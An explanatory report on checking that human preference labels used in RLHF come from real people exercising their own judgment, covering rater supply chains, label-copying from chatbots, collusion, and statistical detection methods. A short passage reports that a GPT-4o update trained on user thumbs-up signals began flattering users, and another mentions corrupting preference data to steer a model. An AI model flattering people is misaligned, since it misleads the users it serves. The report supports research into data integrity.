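# Verifying that human feedback for AI training comes from humans and reflects their judgment

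## How human feedback trains a model, and what there is to verify

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs, which developers use to change how the model behaves. The best-known way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of 2022. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. For example, nearly anyone can pick the kinder of two replies, even though few people could define kindness precisely enough for a program to check.

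The people who choose between replies are called raters. Some are employees of the developer, some work on contract, and some take tasks one at a time. Crowdworkers are raters whom a company finds through an open online platform and pays by the task. The developer rarely watches raters work. It receives a file of choices, in which a choice made after reading both replies looks the same as one made by a chatbot, a stranger using a borrowed account, or a tired person clicking through to the next task.

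Verification has to establish two things that are easily confused: that a human gave the feedback, and that the feedback is what that person thinks. Checking a passport can confirm that someone is a real person, but it won't reveal whether they copied a chatbot's verdict into the form.

### From a choice to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, collects human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimises the language model against the reward model.

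In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking, and the model produces two replies. Reply A warmly says the stress is normal and suggests one practice run and some rest. Reply B curtly tells the user to stop overthinking it. A rater reads both and marks the better one, often on a five- or eight-point scale that records how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to a win or loss before training. The result is a preference label, a record that a rater judged one model response better than another. It doesn't show whether either response is good or even true.

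Developers use a large stock of these labels to train a reward model, which predicts which responses raters prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into one number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

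P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the current gap is 1.39 in favour of A, a label for A gives a loss of 0.22 and a label for B gives a loss of 1.61. The label for B pushes the gap down four times as hard as the label for A pushes it up, so with four labels for A to every one for B, the pushes cancel and the gap doesn't change. The reward model therefore settles, as far as it can, on the gap that reproduces the proportions in the file, and if those proportions are wrong, the scores will be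 wrong too.

The last step involves no people. The main model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the main model towards replies that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting point, because the score only approximates what people want. A choice about one panicking speaker can thus influence replies to many prompts that no rater saw. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model directly on the same labels. It relies on a mathematical relationship between a reward function and the behaviour that best satisfies it. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) covers this method alongside RLHF.

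A developer also cannot check one batch of labels thoroughly and then rely on it for years. Lambert reports that labels work best when the replies in them come from the current family of models, though he concedes that there is little public documentation of this. Each new model therefore needs fresh labels, and the developer has to check again where they came from.

### Who stands between the rater and the developer

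Raters' terms of work vary considerably. For *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the Reuters Institute interviewed a data-labelling analyst at Meta, a trainer who spent six months at xAI (the maker of the Grok chatbot), and a reporter in India who labelled data for Invisible Technologies and earned more by completing more tasks.

Much of the work passes through data vendors, which recruit people to make labels and sell the labels to developers. The chief executive of Mercor, one of these vendors, says its network has more than 100,000 experts, and its rival Surge AI says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that relays Fast Company's reporting. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose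 models, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows one worker, Katya (a pseudonym), through this system. She clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm named Crossing Hurdles and reached a Mercor page for an interview with an AI, which required her to switch on her camera. She closed the tab. Some weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation, talked to the AI interviewer, and agreed to a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of grading criteria, which other workers then reviewed. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training. After the project collapsed, Mercor offered her another, in which she graded conversations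 between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

A recruiter, a vendor, a rater and a reviewer stood between that first task and the developer that paid for it. A vendor may also pass work to a subcontractor, or post it on an open platform with its own sign-up procedure. Each step adds a party that could replace one label with another, and the developer has to rely on that party's account of the steps below it.

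According to Lambert, a small data contract costs the buyer around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. Labels arrive in weekly batches, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. He adds that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Raters also work under time pressure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for anything that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. Under those terms, even honest raters lose money by reading carefully.

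Outsiders can see little of this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They warn that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the large model developers. The network does not include individual raters. They also point out that when many organisations jointly produce a system, responsibility for its faults becomes fragmented.

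Some feedback comes from a product's own users, who are unpaid and under no contract. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better, and it also offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions but have no particular reason to judge with care. Companies usually check paid raters with gold questions, tasks whose correct answers the company already knows, but they cannot insert these into conversations that users write themselves. Cai and Li propose drawing the two replies from models of unequal strength, because an attentive user should favour the stronger model more than half the time and a careless one should not.

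OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users to shape its models. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, it said that an April 2025 update had added those clicks as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI thought that several changes together may have been responsible, and that they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Its explanation does not involve fake clicks. Real users pressed the buttons and presumably meant it, but the model still got worse. Verification cannot prevent this, because authentic judgments can be poor training data.

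### Four questions about any label

For a given label, a developer might want to know four things:

- Person: does a real and unique person hold the account?
- Task: did that person do this task?
- Judgment: is the label that person's own judgment?
- Record: has the label stayed unaltered since?

The person and task questions concern whether a human gave the feedback, and which one. The judgment question concerns whether the feedback is what that human thinks. The record question covers everything that happens to the feedback afterwards, including inside the developer's own systems. A yes to one question does not establish a yes to any other. A background check like Katya's helps answer the person question for the day she was hired, but it cannot show who is at the keyboard three weeks later. Monitoring software is better suited to that, but even if it confirms that she is at the keyboard,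 it cannot show whether she is reading.

Raters work from long instructions rather than simply reporting their tastes, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. A workable definition of "own judgment" is that the rater read both replies and reached the verdict themselves, under whatever instructions they had. This allows a rater to look up a fact, but not to ask a chatbot which reply is better and copy the answer. There is probably no clear boundary for cases in between, such as a rater who sees the chatbot's opinion, thinks about it for a moment and agrees.

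The ways in which feedback goes wrong break different questions:

| Failure | What happens | Question it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made label | A language model chooses, and the rater submits the choice as their own | Judgment; also task, if software runs the account without the rater |
| Account renting | Someone else works through a verified worker's account, for a fee or a share of the pay | Task |
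| Collusion | Raters settle on answers together instead of judging separately | Judgment; also person, if one individual controls several of the accounts |
| Carelessness | The account holder clicks without reading properly | Judgment |
| Alteration | Somebody changes a label after the rater submitted it | Record |

Account renting is unusual because the person using the rented account may be diligent and have sound views, in which case the developer gets an honest human judgment under the wrong name. The developer loses little if it wanted ordinary opinions, but it loses most of what it paid for if it wanted a doctor's opinion or relied on the account's track record.

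Even if every rater is honest, someone with access to the stored labels could alter them. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* treats corrupted preference data as a way to steer what a model learns. In March 2026 a supply-chain attack hit Mercor, and Meta suspended its work with the company. 茄子's account of these events, which draws on Wired, mentions no tampering with labels.

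Developers also openly use language models to produce preference labels, a practice called AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a well-known version, a language model receives a prompt, two replies and a set of written principles, and selects the reply that fits the principles better. Developers do this partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

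A machine-made label might be the same whether it is made openly or secretly, but the developer knows less about the secret one. With AI feedback, the developer chooses the model, writes the principles, and can keep the machine's labels separate from the human ones, or send hard cases to people and easy ones to the machine. With a secretly machine-made label, the developer does not know which model was used or what the rater typed into it. It has also paid the price of a human label, and whoever in the chain made the substitution keeps the difference. Secret machine labels also interfere with checks on AI feedback. A developer that wants to know where its AI feedback departs from human opinion compares the two sets of labels. If the human set is secretly machine-made, the developer is comparing one machine with another and may be wrongly reassured when they agree.

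### Random errors and shared errors

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but more bias. A calculation using the example of the panicking speaker shows why the kind of error matters to a developer. Suppose 80% of people prefer the warm reply, A, and 40% of the labels are bad.

If the bad labels come from careless raters who click at random, the honest 60% of labels add 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percentage points, to A's share. The random 40% split evenly and add another 20, so A wins 68% of the labels and is still clearly ahead. Cai and Li's model of careless users gives the same figure. The expected share in their model is 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the true preference and η, between 0 and 1, is the rater's attentiveness. With p = 0.8 and η = 0.6, this is 0.68.

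If the same 40% instead comes from one language model that many raters secretly consult, and that model always picks the curt reply, A gets only the 48 points from the honest raters. B now beats A, 52% to 48%.

In Bradley–Terry scores, A leads by 1.39 with clean labels and by 0.75 with the coin flips, but trails by 0.08 with the single model. A reward model trained on that last set of labels would be close to indifferent between the two replies, even though four people in five preferred A.

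Buying more labels helps when the bad labels are coin flips, but not when one model supplies them. Coin flips leave A's share at 68%, give or take about five points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000, so a large enough purchase recovers the right order with near certainty. With one model's labels, buying more only brings the measured share closer to 48%, which gives the wrong order.

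Labels chosen at random leave a majority preference intact unless every label is random. But if a majority p of people prefer A, a model that always picks B reverses that preference once it supplies more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the labels. At p = 80% the threshold is 37.5%, which would be severe contamination. It falls to about 17% where people divide 60 to 40, and to 9% at 55 to 45. Much of what raters judge is a matter of tone or emphasis, on which people divide fairly evenly, so a modest amount of undisclosed machine labelling could be enough to reverse the majority there.

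Always picking B is the worst case. A real language model agrees with people on many pairs, and on those its labels keep the same response ahead, sometimes by a wider margin. For example, a model that always picked A would raise A's share to 88%. The damage occurs on pairs where the model and people disagree. Lambert cites one such case, the tendency of language models to prefer their own responses over those of other models. This is a problem if the rater's chatbot also wrote one of the candidates.

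Both humans and machines can make random or shared errors. People have biases in common, and Lambert mentions a weakness for long answers and for flattery. Some behaviour that looks systematic is harmless noise. If a platform shuffles the positions of the replies, a rater who always clicks the one on the left will choose reply A about half the time, as a coin flip would.

Even the benign result of 68% is ambiguous. Attentive raters from a population that splits 68 to 32 would, on average, produce the same proportions as raters from a population that splits 80 to 20 if 40% of the latter's labels were random. Cai and Li give a more extreme example, in which a fully attentive user with a 60% preference for one model produces the same pattern of labels as a user with a 100% preference and an attentiveness of 0.2. To tell the two apart, they have to use outside knowledge of how lopsided preferences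 usually are. Having several raters label the same item and checking how often they agree helps, although raters who all copied from one chatbot would also agree very often.

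## What the labels alone can reveal about who made them

Even a developer that knows nothing about its raters can compare their answers with known correct answers, other raters' answers, or a language model's. These comparisons catch careless raters fairly well, but a rater who copies from a chatbot will score well on many of them.

### Gold questions

Suppose a vendor mixes 20 yes/no gold questions into a rater's work and requires 16 correct answers. A careful rater who gets 95% of them right will pass 99.7% of the time, and someone clicking at random about 0.6% of the time. Partial carelessness is harder to catch, since a rater who reads four questions in five and answers the rest at random still passes about 86% of the time.

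A rater who pastes the questions into a chatbot will pass the gold questions as often as the chatbot would. That is probably very often, because a gold question needs an answer that nobody disputes, and chatbots get most such questions right. Gold questions are harder to write for preference tasks, since many of these have no correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that two raters can legitimately prefer different replies. A vendor can still pair a good reply with an obviously bad one, but a chatbot will pick the good reply too.

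### Agreement between raters

When nobody knows the right answer, the requester (whoever posts the tasks) can check whether raters agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading if one answer is very common. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic, and two raters each mark a random 5% of messages as toxic without reading any. They will agree on 90.5% of the messages. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

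κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the two raters who read nothing score 0.

Suppose two careful raters each get 80% of yes/no items right, with equal numbers of true yeses and noes. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their kappa is 0.36, which looks poor even though both did the job properly. The same arithmetic applies to matters of taste, where raters can disagree without either being wrong. If 80% of people prefer the warm reply, two attentive raters picked at random will agree 68% of the time.

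Kappa describes a pair of raters and gives no clue as to which of them is at fault. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate every rater's error rates and the true answers together. In their model each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each true answer. One rater's table might show that they flag 90% of toxic messages but also 30% of harmless ones. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*:

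1. Start with a rough guess at how common each true answer is and at every rater's table.
2. Use the tables to work out, for each item, the probability of each possible true answer.
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate every rater's table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit to the data stops improving.

The procedure gives accurate raters more weight. On a yes/no item, one rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of their answer by 9. If five raters who are each right 60% of the time all give the opposite answer, they multiply its odds by about 7.6, so the procedure favors the single rater's answer.

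### Why copying defeats these scores

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Raters who copy answers from the same chatbot share its mistakes, but the procedure counts each copy as independent evidence. Suppose five raters label an item, and the procedure currently estimates that each is 80% accurate. Three copied a chatbot's answer of yes, and the other two read the item and answered no. The procedure gives yes an 80% probability. If it counted the three copied answers as one, it would give yes a 20% probability. Because it rates yes as probably right, it then raises its accuracy estimates for the three copiers and lowers them for the two raters who read the item.

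Plain agreement scores have the same fault. Two raters who copy the same model always agree if it gives them both the same answer, so their kappa is 1. Suppose raters choose between two answers, and the model and each honest rater are right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. An honest rater then agrees with other raters, copiers included, 68% of the time. If a fifth of the pool copies the model, the average copier agrees with other raters 74% of the time. A requester who dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would mostly dismiss honest ones.

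### Paying raters to predict each other

Requesters can also use agreement to set pay. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a rater's answers against other raters' answers when no correct answer is known. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate language models, explains the underlying idea that honest and informative answers are more useful than others for predicting what other people will report.

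Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. The rater reports "good" or "bad", the mechanism turns that report into a forecast of what another rater will say, and the rater is paid according to the forecast's accuracy. For example, suppose the requester knows that a second rater finds an item good 70% of the time when the first finds it good, and 40% of the time when the first finds it bad. The requester pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what the second rater said. The rater then expects to earn more by reporting honestly. A rater who thinks the item is good expects 79 cents for reporting "good" and 70 cents for reporting "bad", while a rater who thinks it is bad expects 76 cents for reporting "bad"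 and 67 cents for reporting "good".

Honesty pays only if the other rater is also honest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser guarantee that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that a rater who expects everyone else to make an effort and tell the truth does best by doing the same. In practice, the requester has to know the 70% and 40% figures in advance, which is an obstacle. Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in 2004, which is to ask raters to forecast each other's answers. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another in 2013, in which each rater answers many similar yes/no questions and the requester learns what it needs from the answers.

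Under the resulting rule, the requester pays a rater $1 for each task where their answer matches a peer's answer to that task, and takes back $1 if the same answer matches the peer's answer to a different task. Without the subtraction, lazy raters could earn more than careful ones. In the earlier example, 5% of messages are toxic. If careful raters are right 80% of the time, two of them agree on 68% of messages, but someone who always answers "not toxic" agrees with a careful rater on 77%. With the subtraction, the lazy rater earns nothing on average, and the careful one earns about 3 cents per message.

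With equal numbers of true yeses and noes, and a language model that is also right 80% of the time, the average payments are:

| Rater | Peer | Agree on the same task | Agree on different tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Clicks at random | Anyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers yes | Careful | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copies the model | Careful | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
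| Copies the model | Copies the model | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

A rater who clicks at random earns nothing. A careful rater earns 18 cents whether the peer is careful or copying. A rater who copies also earns 18 cents when the peer is careful, and nearly three times that when the peer is copying too. Copying therefore pays at least as well as careful work, and it takes less time.

Copying a model can pay off even if the model is right only 60% of the time. A copier then earns 6 cents against a careful peer, so copying earns less than careful rating while most raters are honest. But a copier still earns 50 cents against another copier, and once more than about 21% of the pool is copying, a copier earns more than a careful rater. After that, each honest rater who starts copying makes it more attractive to the rest. Lu and colleagues cite a 2016 study of peer grading which found this sort of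 equilibrium, in which every grader takes the same low-effort shortcut and no alternative would make all of them better off.

### Removing the model's share of the agreement

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that the requester can consult a language model too. Their method, the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, has four steps:

1. The requester has a language model label some or all of the tasks.
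2. It sorts the tasks by the model's label. For yes/no tasks, this gives a group that the model marked yes and a group that it marked no.
3. Within each group, it scores raters with the same rule as before, taking the "different task" from the same group.
4. It averages the group scores, giving larger groups more weight.

In the example above, a copier answers yes to every task that the model marked yes. Within that group, the copier agrees with a careful peer as often on different tasks as on the same task, and so earns nothing. Two copiers also earn nothing, because they agree on every task in the group, same or different. Two careful raters agree 68% of the time on the same task and 56% of the time on different tasks in the group, so they earn about 12 cents. They earned 18 cents before, but the rule has removed the part of their agreement that the model could have supplied.

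Real tasks often allow more than two answers. On a five-point scale, the method treats two answers as matching if raters give them to the same task more often than expected by chance, so "A is clearly better" may match "A is slightly better".

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the tasks are alike, the raters are interchangeable, and human judgment is the standard the requester wants. The stronger guarantee covers any form of cheating. It holds if, once the requester's model labels are known, the copiers' labels give almost no further information about the right answer or about what other copiers will say. No strategy can then beat honest work by more than a small margin.

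The weaker guarantee covers only raters who do some tasks honestly and guess or copy on the rest. It requires only that, after the sorting, two careful raters have more in common than either two copiers or a copier and a careful rater. It doesn't cover someone who forms a view, looks at the chatbot's answer and then combines the two. Zhang and colleagues show that this can be profitable if copiers' labels still agree after the sorting. They regard it as complex, impractical and closer to malice than to laziness. That may be too quick, because a rater who glances at a chatbot's verdict before settling on their own is already doing a mild version of it.

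They tested these assumptions on two collections of human labels. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other held 10,461 comparisons between two model replies, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and three small models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families then labelled everything three times.

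The condition for the stronger guarantee failed. Two labels from the same model were still correlated after Zhang and colleagues sorted the tasks by a third label from that model. The condition for the weaker guarantee held almost everywhere, as long as the requester used the same model as the copiers, but it failed for GPT-4 on the comparison data. Their measure sums how far the frequency of each pair of answers departs from chance. After sorting by GPT-4's labels, two people scored 0.225 and two GPT-4 copiers scored 0.256, while random answers gave about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote, but it concerns the strongest model they tested and the kind of label that developers use to train reward models. On that task, their payment rule would pay two GPT-4 copiers more than two honest raters.

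They also tried to pick out the cheats. Nobody knows who cheated in the original data, so they treated the original raters as honest and replaced some of them with three sorts of simulated cheat: raters who copy a model, raters who answer at random, and raters who nearly always give the most common answer. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing gives 0.5. On the comparison data, the average results were:

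| Model that the copiers used | Plain agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Dawid–Skene did as well as the conditioned method or better against four of the five models. Copiers of a weak model are easy to spot because they give odd answers, but copiers of GPT-4 were not. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 trials, the Dawid–Skene AUC was 0.41 or lower, so it tended to rank cheats above honest raters. The conditioned method's AUC stayed at 0.77 or above in nine trials out of ten. Raters today can use much stronger models than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 results are probably the best guide to current conditions.

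An AUC of 0.85 means that the score still ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order, and some of the original raters scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few of them may have been cheating already, or may have drawn unusually hard tasks. A score like this can help a requester decide whose work to examine or estimate the quality of a whole batch, but it is weak evidence for refusing to pay a particular person.

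The requester also has to guess which model the copiers use. If it is unsure, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater once for every candidate model and keeping the lowest score. This did well in simulations where copiers chose between two models and the requester had labels from both. Model labels for half the tasks were usually enough to beat the version of the rule that ignores the model.

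### Collusion between people

Raters can also copy answers from each other. If one member of a group does the tasks and shares the answers, the group is paid the same as if the answers had come from the chatbot. Under the unconditioned rule, members earn 18 cents when paired with careful outsiders and 50 cents when paired with each other.

A group can agree on answers unrelated to the tasks, for example by tossing one coin per task and posting the results in a chat. Members earn 50 cents when paired with each other but nothing when paired with outsiders, and careful raters also earn nothing when paired with a member. If the requester pairs raters at random, the group earns more than careful raters only when it makes up more than about 26% of the pool. Random pairing across a large pool is therefore a decent defence against a small group, but if a large part of the pool uses the same popular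 chatbot, their answers can match without anyone organising it.

Conditioning doesn't help much when the shared source is a private chat, because the requester can't reproduce the chat. The requester can, however, query GPT-4, or measure the length of each reply if it suspects that people are all picking the longer one.

A requester can look for pairs of raters who agree too often. Two independent raters who usually agree 68% of the time would almost never agree on 95 items out of 100, which is nearly six standard deviations above the expected 68. But few pairs share 100 items. In the toxicity data, 3,459 comments with five labels each and 73 comments per worker imply about 237 workers, and if the platform assigned comments at random, an average pair had only one or two comments in common. To run this check, a requester has to give the same large block of tasks to many raters, which means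 paying for many labels per task. Even a clear result shows only that the two accounts' labels had a common source, which could be a group chat, a chatbot, or one person with two accounts.

### Checking raters against an expert or themselves

A requester can check a rater's labels without comparing them with other raters' labels. Liu and colleagues analyse two ways to do this for preference labels, and the contracts a company might base on them. As in Cai and Li's model, η is the share of labels that a rater considers properly, and the rest are coin flips.

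Usually, an expert checks a rater by relabeling a sample of their work. Liu and colleagues show that the two agree with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is the rater's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and c depends on how lopsided the preferences are. If the rater and the expert each have an 80% chance of preferring one particular reply, c is 0.36, and a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 68% of the time. If the chance is 60%, c falls to 0.04 and agreement falls to 52%. A rater who reads nothing agrees 50% of the time. To tell a fully attentive rater from one who reads nothing, with a 5% chance of error either way, the expert would have to check about 80 labels when the chance is 80% and nearly 7,000 when it is 60%.

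Liu and colleagues ran a related calculation on four public preference datasets, unrealistically assuming that the checker knows exactly what share of people prefer each reply. On three of the four, where people are often nearly evenly divided, the checker needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one below a threshold such as 80% or 90% attention. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would need several hundred of them checked every week, and Liu and colleagues remark that the company might then as well have the experts do the labelling.

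Their alternative is to show raters some of the same comparisons twice and count how often the two answers match. The probability of a match is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of tasks the rater attends to and δ allows for people who change their minds even when paying attention. With δ at 0.1, a fully attentive rater matches 95% of the time, one who attends to 80% of the tasks matches 86% of the time, and one who never reads matches 50% of the time. Public disagreement doesn't affect these rates, because each rater is compared only with themselves. For a rater who attends to 90% of the tasks, one repeated comparison gives about as much information as sixteen expert checks on pairs with an 80–20 split, as measured by Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity.

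The company then has to turn these checks into pay. Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort that it cannot see directly. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike effort and also dislike uncertain pay. A rater with unlucky checks loses money despite working well, so the company has to pay extra to make up for the risk. They measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw η directly:

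- With a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(I·n·log n), where n is the number of checks and I is the Fisher information in each.
- With pay that rises in a straight line with the share of checks passed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/(I·n), and no other contract can shrink it at a faster rate.

Doubling the number of checks halves the shortfall under the straight-line contract but cuts it by only about 30% under the bonus. If raters didn't mind risk, the straight-line contract would eliminate the shortfall, however few checks the company made.

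These results come from theorems and simulations, and nobody was paid under the contracts. A bigger difficulty is that the model includes only considered labels and coin flips. A rater who asks the same chatbot about the same pair twice will usually get the same verdict. If the chatbot repeats itself 98% of the time, a rater who copies it is more consistent than the attentive rater, who repeats 95% of labels, and earns more under the contract for almost no work. Paying for consistency discourages random clicking, but it can also encourage raters to copy a chatbot, since that is the easiest way to be consistent.

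### When the model answers as people do

A test of whether a rater copied can err by accusing an honest rater or by clearing a copier. By Le Cam's lemma, a standard result that Liu and colleagues use in their proofs, the rates of these two errors add up to 1 − TV for the best possible test. TV (total variation distance) measures how differently honest and copied labels are distributed, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. If a model gives each answer to each task as often as people do, TV is 0 for a single rater's labels. The labels then contain no evidence of their source, and the error rates of any test add up to 1. For example, a test that catches 30% of copiers also accuses 30% of honest raters.

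Whether models are this close to people depends on the task. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested two in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* The first was rating films from 1 to 5, with data from MovieLens 100K, and the second was judging the truthfulness of politicians' COVID-19 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a three-level scale. They took a group of human raters (19 for the films, 43 for the statements), replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and recalculated the group's agreement. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it can handle many raters and missing labels.

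They then ran an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis was that replacing a person with the model changes alpha by more than a set margin. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the change is within the margin, whereas in an ordinary test it is evidence of a difference. They based the margin on how much alpha varied between two groups of people. The test combines two one-sided tests, one against a rise larger than the margin and one against a fall larger than the margin, and the larger of the two p-values decides the result.

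| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Deciding p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Deciding p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

On MovieLens, the test rejects the hypothesis that GPT-4o mini changes agreement by more than the margin (p = 0.004), so by this measure the model's labels pass as human. On PolitiFact, the test doesn't reject it (p = 0.155), but that doesn't show that the model's labels can be distinguished from people's. Random labels came slightly closer to passing than the model's did (p = 0.092), which suggests that the test could hardly distinguish human labels from others on that task. The people on PolitiFact agreed with each other only slightly more than they would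 by chance, and the margin varied widely from run to run.

The MovieLens result also needs some caution, because its p-value tended to fall as He and colleagues drew more random resamples of the same ratings, and extra resamples add no new evidence. Labels can differ even when alpha is unchanged. On PolitiFact, GPT-4o mini avoided the ends of the scale, which a requester might notice even though average agreement barely changed.

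He and colleagues also replaced only one person at a time. If ten of the 19 film raters had secretly used GPT-4o mini, their ratings would have matched each other far more closely than ratings from ten different people, and alpha would probably have risen. So on a task that models do well, ten people copying a model's answers can be detectable from the labels even when one is not. The ten could make themselves harder to spot by using different chatbots or telling the chatbot to answer as different kinds of film-goer.

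A requester can get more evidence by asking raters to explain their labels. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a written explanation carries far more. The requester could run the explanation through software that looks for machine-written text, or score it by peer prediction. Lu and colleagues used peer prediction on reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, scoring each review by how much it improved a language model's prediction of another review. A second version gave credit only for what a reviewer added beyond the paper's abstract. On average, human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's, and the second version penalised the machine reviews more heavily. A person reviewing a research paper could contribute something that those models missed, but a rater explaining why they preferred one of two short replies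 may have little to add that a chatbot wouldn't also have written.

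## How often paid workers use language models, and what reduces it

Labels alone often can't show that a worker copied from a chatbot. A web page can also record actions such as typing, copying and pasting, and a written answer carries traces of how it was produced. Several research groups have used these signals on live crowdsourcing platforms to estimate how many workers use language models. The estimates range from under 1% to over 80%, mainly because the groups studied different platforms and tasks and counted different things.

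### An early count on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out. They chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Horta Ribeiro had also run a version of the task before chatbots were common, which gave them 128 good summaries written by people.

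They needed those summaries to build a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. Detectors sold for general use did badly on this kind of writing. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on the old human summaries, the original abstracts, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions the workers received. It correctly sorted 99% of the summaries kept out of its training, and 97% when the summaries came from abstracts it had never seen. ChatGPT's summaries resembled each other so closely that a small model could learn to recognise them.

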